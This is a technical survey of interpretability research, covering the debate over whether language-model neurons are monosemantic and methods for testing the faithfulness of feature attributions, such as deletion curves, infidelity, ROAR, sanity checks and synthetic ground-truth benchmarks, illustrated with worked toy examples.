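SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed hard to interpret. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Two neurons can hold three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart, but each neuron then responds to at least two of them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still take this view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They write that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context, so researchers need learned components to separate them.

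Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged this view in October 2026. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. According to the essay, most neurons that seem to mix concepts first detected one concept and then expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself".

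Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the Stanford researcher Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch.

Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire followed it with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That is an easy comparison, and the descriptions were most precise for strong activations.

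The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation that lists every neuron involved in a prediction would be far too long to read, however clear each neuron is. These results don't show that any one neuron mixes concepts.

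In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons by what they add to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based only on what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

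This result is compatible with part of what Turner and colleagues argue. A neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, yet never contribute both at once. That is clear enough for explaining a single prediction, but reading the network's weights like a computer program requires each neuron to have one meaning in every context.

The two sides may also be describing partly different places in the network. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that concepts overlap in this stream but not in the neurons that read from it and write to it, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, analysts could study neurons directly but would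 still need learned directions for the stream. The weekday circle would need a group of units in either case, because no single number can track a position around a circle without jumping at some point.

For practical work, the better unit depends on the task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons without using labelled examples, then used them to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered about as well as trained methods. Neurons also avoid the reconstruction error of an SAE and don't change when someone trains a new dictionary, so they are a sensible first choice if no labels are available.

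## Testing faithfulness by changing the input or the model

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model does, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people's judgements of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because people could recognise a faithful explanation only if they already understood the model.

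Comparing explanations with human labels has the same problem. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If a classifier recognises the car by the road, a faithful heatmap highlights the road, but it would score poorly on overlap with the car.

An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the prediction. Explanations can also mislead people, which is more worrying. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

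A better model doesn't guarantee more faithful explanations either. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), one training method made image classifiers more robust to a misleading shortcut but lowered the measured fidelity of their explanations.

Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input or the model and comparing the result with what the explanation implies. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a single counterexample is weak evidence of how useful it is.

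### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores that Kavak and Wachinger used to compare baselines for images. To calculate the deletion score:

1. Rank the features by their scores.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Compute the area under the curve of outputs.

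If sk is the output after k replacements and d is the number of features, the area is

(1/d) Σk=1…d (sk−1 + sk)/2

A lower area is better. The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a higher area is better.

In the four-feature example f(x) = 2x1 + x2·x3 at x = (1, 2, 1, 1), SHAP with marginal sampling gives scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Deleting features in that order, by setting them to 0, gives outputs of 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The area under the deletion curve is 1, the lowest possible. Random orders average 1.58, and the worst order gives 2.5. Occlusion gives scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0, so three features tie, and the area is 1 or 1.5 depending on how the software breaks the tie.

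A low area shows that the output depends on the top-ranked features, at least with this replacement value. But the test uses only the order of the scores. Conditional sampling gives scores of 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9. These put the features in the same order and so produce the same perfect area, even though x4, which the model ignores, gets almost as much credit as x1.

The replacement value matters a lot. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the pixels restored to a plain canvas form an oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings.

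In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by their deletion scores on over 2,000 photographs, and found that the ranking changed with the replacement value. They prove that this can happen even in a linear model, where replacing inputs with zeros favours gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion, while replacing them with uniform noise favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in their neural network.

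Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still very unlike real photographs, so methods scored well mainly by making the image recognisable quickly. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information in a region and kept the image realistic.

A method can also be optimised for the test used to evaluate it. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to produce heatmaps that maximise the area under the insertion curve. Training for this makes sense if the curve measures what the user cares about, but a large area is then no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. Møller and colleagues also report other tests. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* describes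 a milder form of the problem, in which a method that scores words by the effect of zeroing them should, in theory, come first in a test that removes words and measures the change in probability.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Explanations of text often consist of a short list of words. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, tests a list R with two measures:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

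sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here s is the probability the model assigns to the class it originally predicted. High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the listed words. Low sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it means the listed words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

In the four-feature example, with f in place of s and zeros for missing features, lists of two features score as follows:

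| List | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 4 | 2 |
| x2 and x3 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 and x4 | 2 | 2 |

The last list includes a feature that the model ignores, yet it matches the others on sufficiency and ties with x2 and x3 on both measures. Listing every feature gives perfect scores, so the analyst should compare only lists of equal length. *ERASER* also averages scores over lists of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

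An explanation can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose two alarms are on and either alone is enough to produce the model's output. A list with only one of them gets 0 on both measures, which is the best possible score for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct, because the listed alarm is enough to produce the output but isn't necessary for it.

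### Checking the size of the scores

Faithfulness correlation and infidelity also use the sizes of the scores. Faithfulness correlation deletes random sets S of a fixed size and compares the total score of each set with the drop in the output:

Corr( Σj∈S φj , f(x) − f(x without S) )

where φj is the score of feature j. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), is the average squared error of the predicted change:

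E[ (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here I is a random change to the input, and a lower result is better. The formula treats the scores φ as slopes, so φ·I is the predicted change in the output. SHAP scores are contributions, so when testing them, the I in φ·I should be 1 for each deleted feature and 0 for the rest. The product is then the total score of the deleted features.

Deleting x2 or x3 alone lowers f by 2, and deleting both also lowers it by 2. SHAP's scores of 1 and 1 are therefore too small for either deletion alone but exactly right for the two together. Occlusion's scores of 2 and 2 are right for each deletion alone but predict a drop of 4 for both. Averaging over all sets of each size gives these values of infidelity:

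| Features deleted at once | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Three | 0.50 | 2 |
| Four | 0 | 4 |

When two features are deleted, the methods tie on total squared error, at 4 each, because SHAP is wrong by 1 for four of the six pairs and occlusion is wrong by 2 for one. But faithfulness correlation on the same six pairs is higher for SHAP (0.87) than for occlusion (0.71).

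Low infidelity shows that the scores predict the effects of the changes used in the test, but they may be wrong about other changes. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of changes, as occlusion does here for single deletions. The choice of changes can therefore often determine which method has the lowest infidelity.

A high faithfulness correlation shows only that sets with larger total scores tend to cause larger drops. Adding 5 to every SHAP score gives 7, 6, 6 and 5, and the correlation is still 0.87, even though x4's score rises from 0 to 5. Multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change the correlation either. Infidelity would detect both errors.

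### Removing features and retraining

The output may also fall just because deletion makes the input unrealistic. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to avoid this:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test example.
2. Remove the top-scoring k% of features from each example.
3. Train a new model on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
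4. Repeat with randomly chosen features, and for several values of k.

The score at each k is

accuracy after random removal − accuracy after removal by the explanation

A large positive score shows that the removed features held information about the target that the remaining features couldn't supply. The score describes the data more than the original model. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) stresses that a conclusion about the retrained model may not hold for the original.

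In the four-feature example, ROAR can give a better score to an explanation that wrongly includes a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose one explanation ranks x1 and x2 highest in every row, while another ranks x1 and the unused x4 highest. Without x1 and x2, the best new model can still use x4 in place of x1, and its squared loss rises by 1.76. Without x1 and x4, it rises by 4. The second explanation scores better because ROAR favors the larger rise in loss.

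The new model can also learn from the pattern of removal. If a heatmap marks the outline of a dog, the missing pixels form a dog-shaped hole, and the new model can predict "dog" from that shape. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that the test then doesn't measure how much information the removal destroyed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes remove-and-debias (ROAD), which hides the shape of the holes by filling them with noisy estimates of the missing pixels. ROAD also reduces the computation needed for retraining.

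*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that processing heatmaps without using the model, for example by blurring them, changed ROAR's results and also affected ROAD's. Blurring can't add information about the model, so a better score after blurring isn't evidence that the heatmap is more faithful.

### Randomising the model's weights

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses what it learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018):

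1. Explain a prediction of the trained network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, either all at once, one layer after another, or in a single layer while the others stay the same.
3. Explain the same input again and measure how similar the two explanations are.

The test computes sim(φ(f, x), φ(f_random, x)), where sim is often a rank correlation or a measure of how alike two images look. The explanation method passes if this value is low. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes a companion test that compares the trained network with one trained on shuffled labels.

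The best-known result was that guided backpropagation failed. This method passes only positive signals back through the network and produces sharp, attractive heatmaps. Those heatmaps hardly changed when the network's weights were random. Plain gradients and integrated gradients passed.

Passing the test shows that the explanation depends on the weights, but it may depend on them in the wrong way. If a faulty program swapped the scores of x1 and x4 in the four-feature example, the explanation would still change whenever the model's coefficients did. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient.

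*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes even the failures, finding that the results depend on the data. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed. Its heatmaps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked clearly different for a random network. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. The earlier failures may have occurred because a heatmap for any network tends to highlight the prominent object when an image has only one.

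Researchers still use the argument behind the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies it to systems that describe a network's activations in words and then rebuild the activations from the description. Rebuilding could succeed even if the description were a code no human could read, so accurate rebuilding doesn't show that the text explains anything.

### Why the tests disagree

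Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a case in which three tests rank the same explanations in conflicting orders. The model has four features that are either on or off, and its score is 20 when all are on. Switching off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. With only two features on, the scores are:

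- 1 for features 1 and 2
- 7 for features 2 and 3
- 6 for features 3 and 4
- 5 for features 1 and 4

Infidelity here uses single deletions, while the other two tests use each explanation's top two features.

| Explanation | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
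| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. A exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature. Keeping only B's top two features, 2 and 3, gives a score of 7, higher than keeping only the top two from A or C. Removing C's top two, 3 and 4, lowers the score the most, to 1.

All of these results are valid measurements. The explanations differ in what they get right, which is possible because the features interact. In an additive model, the effects of deleting single features would add up, and the explanation that listed those effects would come first in all three tests.

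Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims. For example, a list of features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. They recommend choosing a test by considering the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

One example is the notice that US lenders must send to refused applicants, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this reference should be someone close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, official guidance gives a similar comparison as an example, and the applicant needs to know where they fell short.

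Explanations are harder to judge when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice limited to the two largest reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

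Ranking factors by their individual effects isn't always better. If two factors are bad and either alone triggers a penalty, neither gets any credit, as with the two alarms. Shanklin and colleagues narrow the options but leave the choice open, so a lender could still pick whichever test its explanations pass. Choosing and justifying the test before seeing results would prevent that.

### Testing the tests

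A test of faithfulness should at least rank an intact explanation above a damaged copy. Selbæk and Hammer checked this on their 13 real datasets by damaging the effect curves from partial dependence, ALE, SHAP and LIME. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times each curve's own. They also shuffled each curve's values, which preserves the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values.

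The table shows how often each measure ranked the intact explanation first; random ranking would give 50%. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Sparseness and complexity measure how much an explanation concentrates its scores on a few features.

| Measure | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled | Average over all four kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
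| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Rebuilt predictions | 93% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Maximum sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | 34% | 34% | 28% | 32% |

The difference between faithfulness correlation and rebuilt predictions, Selbæk and Hammer's own measure, could easily be due to chance. Sparseness and complexity usually favoured the damaged explanation, because noise inflates some scores at random and makes an explanation look more concentrated. Neither of these two measures compares the explanation with the model, so a good result on them shouldn't count as evidence of faithfulness in a benchmark.

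Infidelity detected strong noise but ranked the shuffled explanation above the intact one in about two thirds of comparisons. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that it mostly measures the size of the scores. The settings may be partly responsible, because the experiment used small random changes to the input, which suit slopes, but the scores were contributions. A contribution changes sign at the feature's average even when the slope is constant, so over many rows the intact contributions match the slope no better than shuffled ones do. Shuffling can also shrink the scores, because interpolating between two points on a shuffled curve averages two unrelated numbers. Repeating the experiment with deletions would show whether the problem is infidelity itself.

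The high scores also need careful interpretation. Noise and shuffling both make a curve jagged, and maximum sensitivity detects jaggedness but doesn't measure whether the curve is correct. An explanation that gave every input the same scores would have a perfect maximum sensitivity of zero. The experiment also didn't include damage that faithfulness correlation can't detect, such as adding the same number to every score. Selbæk and Hammer note that damaging the attributions before turning them into curves might change the ranking of the measures.

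### A protocol for testing an explanation

The test should match what the reader will use the explanation for:

| What the reader wants to know | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| What happens if I reset one feature? | Infidelity with single deletions |
| What happens if I reset several features together? | Infidelity with deletions of that number of features |
| Which features does this prediction depend on? | Comprehensiveness or a deletion curve |
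| Which features are enough to produce it? | Sufficiency or an insertion curve |
| Which features hold information about the target that the others can't replace? | Removal with retraining |

The analyst can then proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the removal scheme in advance.** State the replacement value, how many features to remove at a time, which output to measure and how to break ties. Kavak and Wachinger, for example, specify not only the average colour that replaces removed pixels but also the 100 removal steps and, for faithfulness correlation, the 100 random sets of 7,526 values, about 5% of each image.
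2. **Score a random control.** Replace the explanation with random numbers of similar size, or use a random order if the test depends only on ranks.
3. **Score a shuffled control.** Keep the explanation's own values but assign them to the wrong features or, for a curve, to the wrong feature values. With single deletions in the four-feature example, SHAP's infidelity is 0.5, while shuffled copies of its scores average 1.5.
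4. **Compare over many inputs.** The explanation should clearly beat both controls. If the shuffled control wins, check whether the scores and the test use the same scale, and choose another test if they do.
5. **Repeat with a second plausible replacement value.** If the ranking of methods changes, report both rankings.
6. **Report the controls next to the result.** A deletion area of 1 means little by itself, but a reader who also sees the random order's 1.58 can judge how much the explanation adds.

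## Testing methods on problems with known answers

The results of a faithfulness test depend on which changes the analyst makes to the input or the model. The analyst can also test a method on a problem with a known answer, such as the four-feature example f(x) = 2x1 + x2·x3, and check whether the method finds that answer.

An analyst can generate data by a chosen rule and train a model on it, but the model may not learn that rule. Writing the model by hand ensures that the analyst knows what it computes, but a handwritten model may behave differently from a trained one. The analyst can also alter real data so that only a planted cue predicts the label, for instance by giving X-ray images random labels and stamping a watermark on every image labelled positive.

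### The data's answer and the model's answer

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. Either set can be the right answer to a test problem, and the two differ whenever the model has learned something other than the intended rule.

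Suppose an analyst generates data from the four-feature example and trains a model that learns x1 + 0.9x4 + x2·x3, using x4 as a partial substitute for x1. At x = (1, 2, 1, 1), Shapley values with marginal sampling are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. These scores describe the model correctly, but an analyst who compares them with the rule behind the data will blame the explanation for crediting x4. If the model instead learns the rule perfectly and the analyst uses conditional sampling, the scores are 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the model uses x4. The scores are almost the same in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from them whether the credit for x4 comes from the model or the method.

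This happens with trained networks too. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) generated images whose labels depended on objects at both the centre and the edge. A network reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. A faithful heatmap of that network would score lower because it left out the centre. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found a similar problem in a test where the official answer was a house-shaped pattern of nodes, because the square or the triangle alone was nearly always enough for a correct prediction.

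Answers marked by people have the same weakness. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) applied one method, Grad-CAM, to three versions of a network that detects lung disease in chest X-rays. All three were about equally accurate, with an AUC of 0.83 or 0.84. The explanations were scored by hit rate, which measures how often the heatmap points to the marked region. For one condition, the hit rate was 0.11 for the original network and 0.58 and 0.03 for the other two, so the score measured the network and the explanation together.

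### Checking that the model learned the planted rule

Some early benchmarks assumed that a model would use any feature that predicted the label. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) controlled how often certain features appeared in its images and inferred how much more important a feature was to one model than to another. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) counter in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that if the background predicts the label perfectly, a model can ignore an object that also predicts it.

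They solve this by weakening every other clue. For a task with two classes, they keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then plant a cue that matches the resulting label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, the limit is 50%, and such a model has about a 0.3% chance of getting 60% or more of 200 test images right. Accuracy that high is therefore strong evidence that the model uses the cue.

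A model can be accurate and still rely on features it shouldn't. In the example above, with noise of variance 1, the model that relies partly on x4 explains 80% of the variance of Y, compared with 83% for the true rule. An analyst could easily miss that difference. Changing x4 alone makes the reliance obvious, because the prediction moves by 0.9 per unit when it shouldn't move at all. A third check is to test the model on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. In the watermark experiment with cats and dogs, the accuracy of the confounded models fell sharply on such data.

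### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) generated 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels for each version of four tasks. The images contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in Tetris.

| Task | Rule |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left means one class, and an L near the bottom right means the other |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they scale the background instead of being added to it |
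| Moving shapes | A T or an L appears anywhere, in any of four rotations |
| XOR | Both shapes always appear, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match |

The background was independent noise, smoothed noise in which nearby pixels are similar, or a photograph. Clark and colleagues trained up to three kinds of model on each version, from logistic regression to a convolutional network, and adjusted the strength of the shapes until average accuracy was at least 80%. They then compared sixteen explanation methods with four baselines that don't use the model: two edge filters, random numbers and the image itself.

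No method was best in every test. Smoothed backgrounds lowered most scores, and models with similar accuracy often produced very different heatmaps. With smoothed backgrounds, an edge filter outperformed nearly all the methods on moving shapes and XOR, partly because smooth noise has few edges, which makes the shapes easy for the filter to detect.

The benchmark takes its correct answers from the data, so it counts any importance outside the shapes as an error. But a good model should use nearby background pixels (suppressors) to cancel smooth noise, and the accuracy figures suggest that the models did. In the linear task, logistic regression reached 100% accuracy with smoothed noise and only 90% with independent noise, although the shapes were fainter in the smoothed version. Some of the "false positives" may therefore be faithful descriptions of the model. Clark and colleagues also note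 that a model may use only part of a shape, and one of their measures, the share of importance that falls on the shapes, doesn't penalise explanations that highlight only that part.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduced PatternLocal, a later method that did better on this benchmark. PatternLocal starts from a linear explanation, such as one from LIME, and replaces each feature's weight with the feature's covariance with the explanation's output, divided by the variance of that output. Rows near the one being explained count more in this calculation. For the suppressor example x1 = s + d and x2 = d, the new weights are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

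PatternLocal can do worse when the test checks which features the model uses. In the four-feature example at x = (1, 2, 1, 1), the gradient is 2, 1, 2 and 0. If all rows count equally, PatternLocal turns this into 0.22, 0.11, 0.22 and 0.20. The model ignores x4, but x4 gets nearly as much credit as x1 because the two are correlated. A good result on *XAI-TRIS* is therefore evidence that a method finds features related to the target, and weaker evidence that it finds the features a model uses.

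### Planted cues in photographs and reviews

Zhou and colleagues tested saliency maps on photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. They gave the photographs random labels, then altered only those with a positive label, using a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Because the labels were random, the 70 of 100 networks that reached at least 95% accuracy relied almost entirely on the alteration. A good saliency map for these networks should place nearly all its importance in the altered region.

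None of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would place 40%. A missing watermark was as informative as a visible one, so Zhou and colleagues count the place where a watermark could have been as part of the correct answer. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

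The 95% threshold is slightly weaker than it seems, because accuracy depends only on which class the model predicts, while an attribution explains the model's score. The bird's features could raise the probability from 0.8 to 0.95 without changing the predicted class, and an attribution should then give them some importance.

A test on text used beer reviews with random labels. Every article ("a", "an" or "the") was changed to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A network with attention weights reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of each review predicted the label. Over 11 training runs, these articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage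 points, so a single run could have made the method look much better or worse than it was on average.

In a 2026 study, Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlight a watermark whether or not it was informative in training. Zhou and colleagues tested only models that used the cue, so the better results for images may partly reflect how conspicuous the cue was. SHAP's share rose during training as the models learned to use the watermark, which suggests that SHAP also responded to learning. A planted-cue test should include a second model, trained on data where the cue appears equally often with every label.

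### Models written by hand

Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. Their network has 17 layers and counts the pixels of each colour to find the dominant one, so they know exactly which pixels matter.

Whether a method passed often depended on its settings. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with the usual black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a grey that is almost black. LIME passed with one algorithm for dividing the image into segments and failed with another. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong.

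They also used the network to check tests of faithfulness. In one version, they added channels that react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. They then ranked the explanation methods by insertion score and by deletion score, and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answer. Adding the channels lowered the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion and from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore make an otherwise fairly informative insertion score almost useless.

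Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 formulas from sums of single-feature effects and interactions. Every method they tested became less accurate as interactions grew larger or more numerous. They also trained models with a known additive structure on real data. On three tabular datasets, SHAP's average error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

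SHAP's error is low partly because marginal sampling recovers additive effects exactly. The test also compares only the total score of x2 and x3 with the value of x2·x3. When the product is 2, SHAP's scores of 1 and 1 have zero error, but so would scores of 5 and −3. A low error therefore doesn't show that a reader could discover the interaction from the explanation.

### What the 2026 benchmarks add

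Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the known answer from the trained model. They extend FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-drawn birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak and wings. A part's true importance is how much the model's score drops when the part is removed. FunnyBirds includes birds with missing parts in the training data so that removing a part doesn't create an unfamiliar image. The new version adds black-and-white silhouettes, time series that trace a bird's outline, and a table with three features.

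The results below measure the overlap between each explanation and the answer, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

These results confirm the older finding that no method is best for every kind of data. KernelSHAP probably failed on time series because it treated up to 1,251 time steps as separate features. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest overlap on silhouettes but the highest score, 0.93, for distinguishing important pixels from randomly chosen ones.

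The gradient does well on the table largely because of how the paper defines importance there. Each feature takes one of 101 values from 0 to 1, and its importance is the change in the output when it falls by one step, which is close to the definition of a slope. In the four-feature example at x = (1, 2, 1, 1), lowering each feature by 0.01 changes the output by 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and 0, in proportion to the gradient. If importance instead meant the effect of setting each feature to zero, occlusion would get the perfect score.

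*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests a new method for tabular data on generated tables with 20 features and 5,000 rows. It derives the correct explanation from the rule behind the data and scores the method only on test rows that the network classified correctly, about 84% to 92% of them. This excludes the network's obvious mistakes, but a network can predict the right class while relying on the wrong feature. On the non-linear tables, each feature's correct score is the slope of the true rule for that feature times the feature's value. Gradient × input has the same form, so the test favours methods of that kind.

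To test class activation maps, Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help to predict the class, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy. But a network might still recognise a square by its corners, while the test treats the whole shape as the correct answer.

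They used these images to check which measures of heatmap quality gave high scores to heatmaps that matched the shapes. Average drop, a popular measure of how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the highlighted region, did worst. A nearly uniform heatmap can score well on it. Their own measure, ARCC, did best. It combines a removal test with rewards for stable and compact heatmaps, and many of the planted shapes are small, which favours a measure that rewards compactness. On FunnyBirds, ARCC was no better than the removal test alone, so its advantage may not carry over to images where the model uses a large region.

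### Testing your own case

A published benchmark rarely matches the reader's data, model and question. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first try the planned method on a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature. For a table or a time series, it could go as follows:

1. **Keep the features and discard the target.** Using the real rows preserves the dependence between features exactly. If the rows are confidential, simulate new ones and check that each feature is as predictable from the others as in the real table.
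2. **Write a rule that contains the relationship you are looking for.** Include a decoy, which is a feature that correlates with a planted one but has no effect.
3. **Add noise to the new target.** Choose the amount so that a good model would explain about as much variance as your real model does.
4. **Train the same type of model.** Use the same number of rows and the same tuning procedure.
5. **Check that the model learned the rule.** Compare its error on new rows with the noise, then change the planted features and the decoy one at a time and compare the model's response with the rule's.
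6. **Run the explanation method twice,** once on the rule itself and once on the trained model.
7. **Repeat without the planted relationship.** This shows how often the method reports something that isn't there.

| Relationship | Rule to plant | Decoy | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | An effect that is flat up to a threshold and then rises | A feature correlated with the planted one | The curve bends near the threshold, and the decoy's curve is flat |
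| Interaction | The product of two features, each with its mean subtracted | A correlated pair whose effects only add up | The planted pair ranks first |
| Lag | A target equal to the input seven steps earlier, plus noise | Lags 6 and 8, which resemble lag 7 in most real series | Lag 7 gets clearly more credit than its neighbours |

Baer's package *xaitimesynth* creates test problems for brief events in time series by adding a pattern to a background signal and recording the time window the pattern occupies. For images and text, random labels and a planted cue also create a problem with a known answer.

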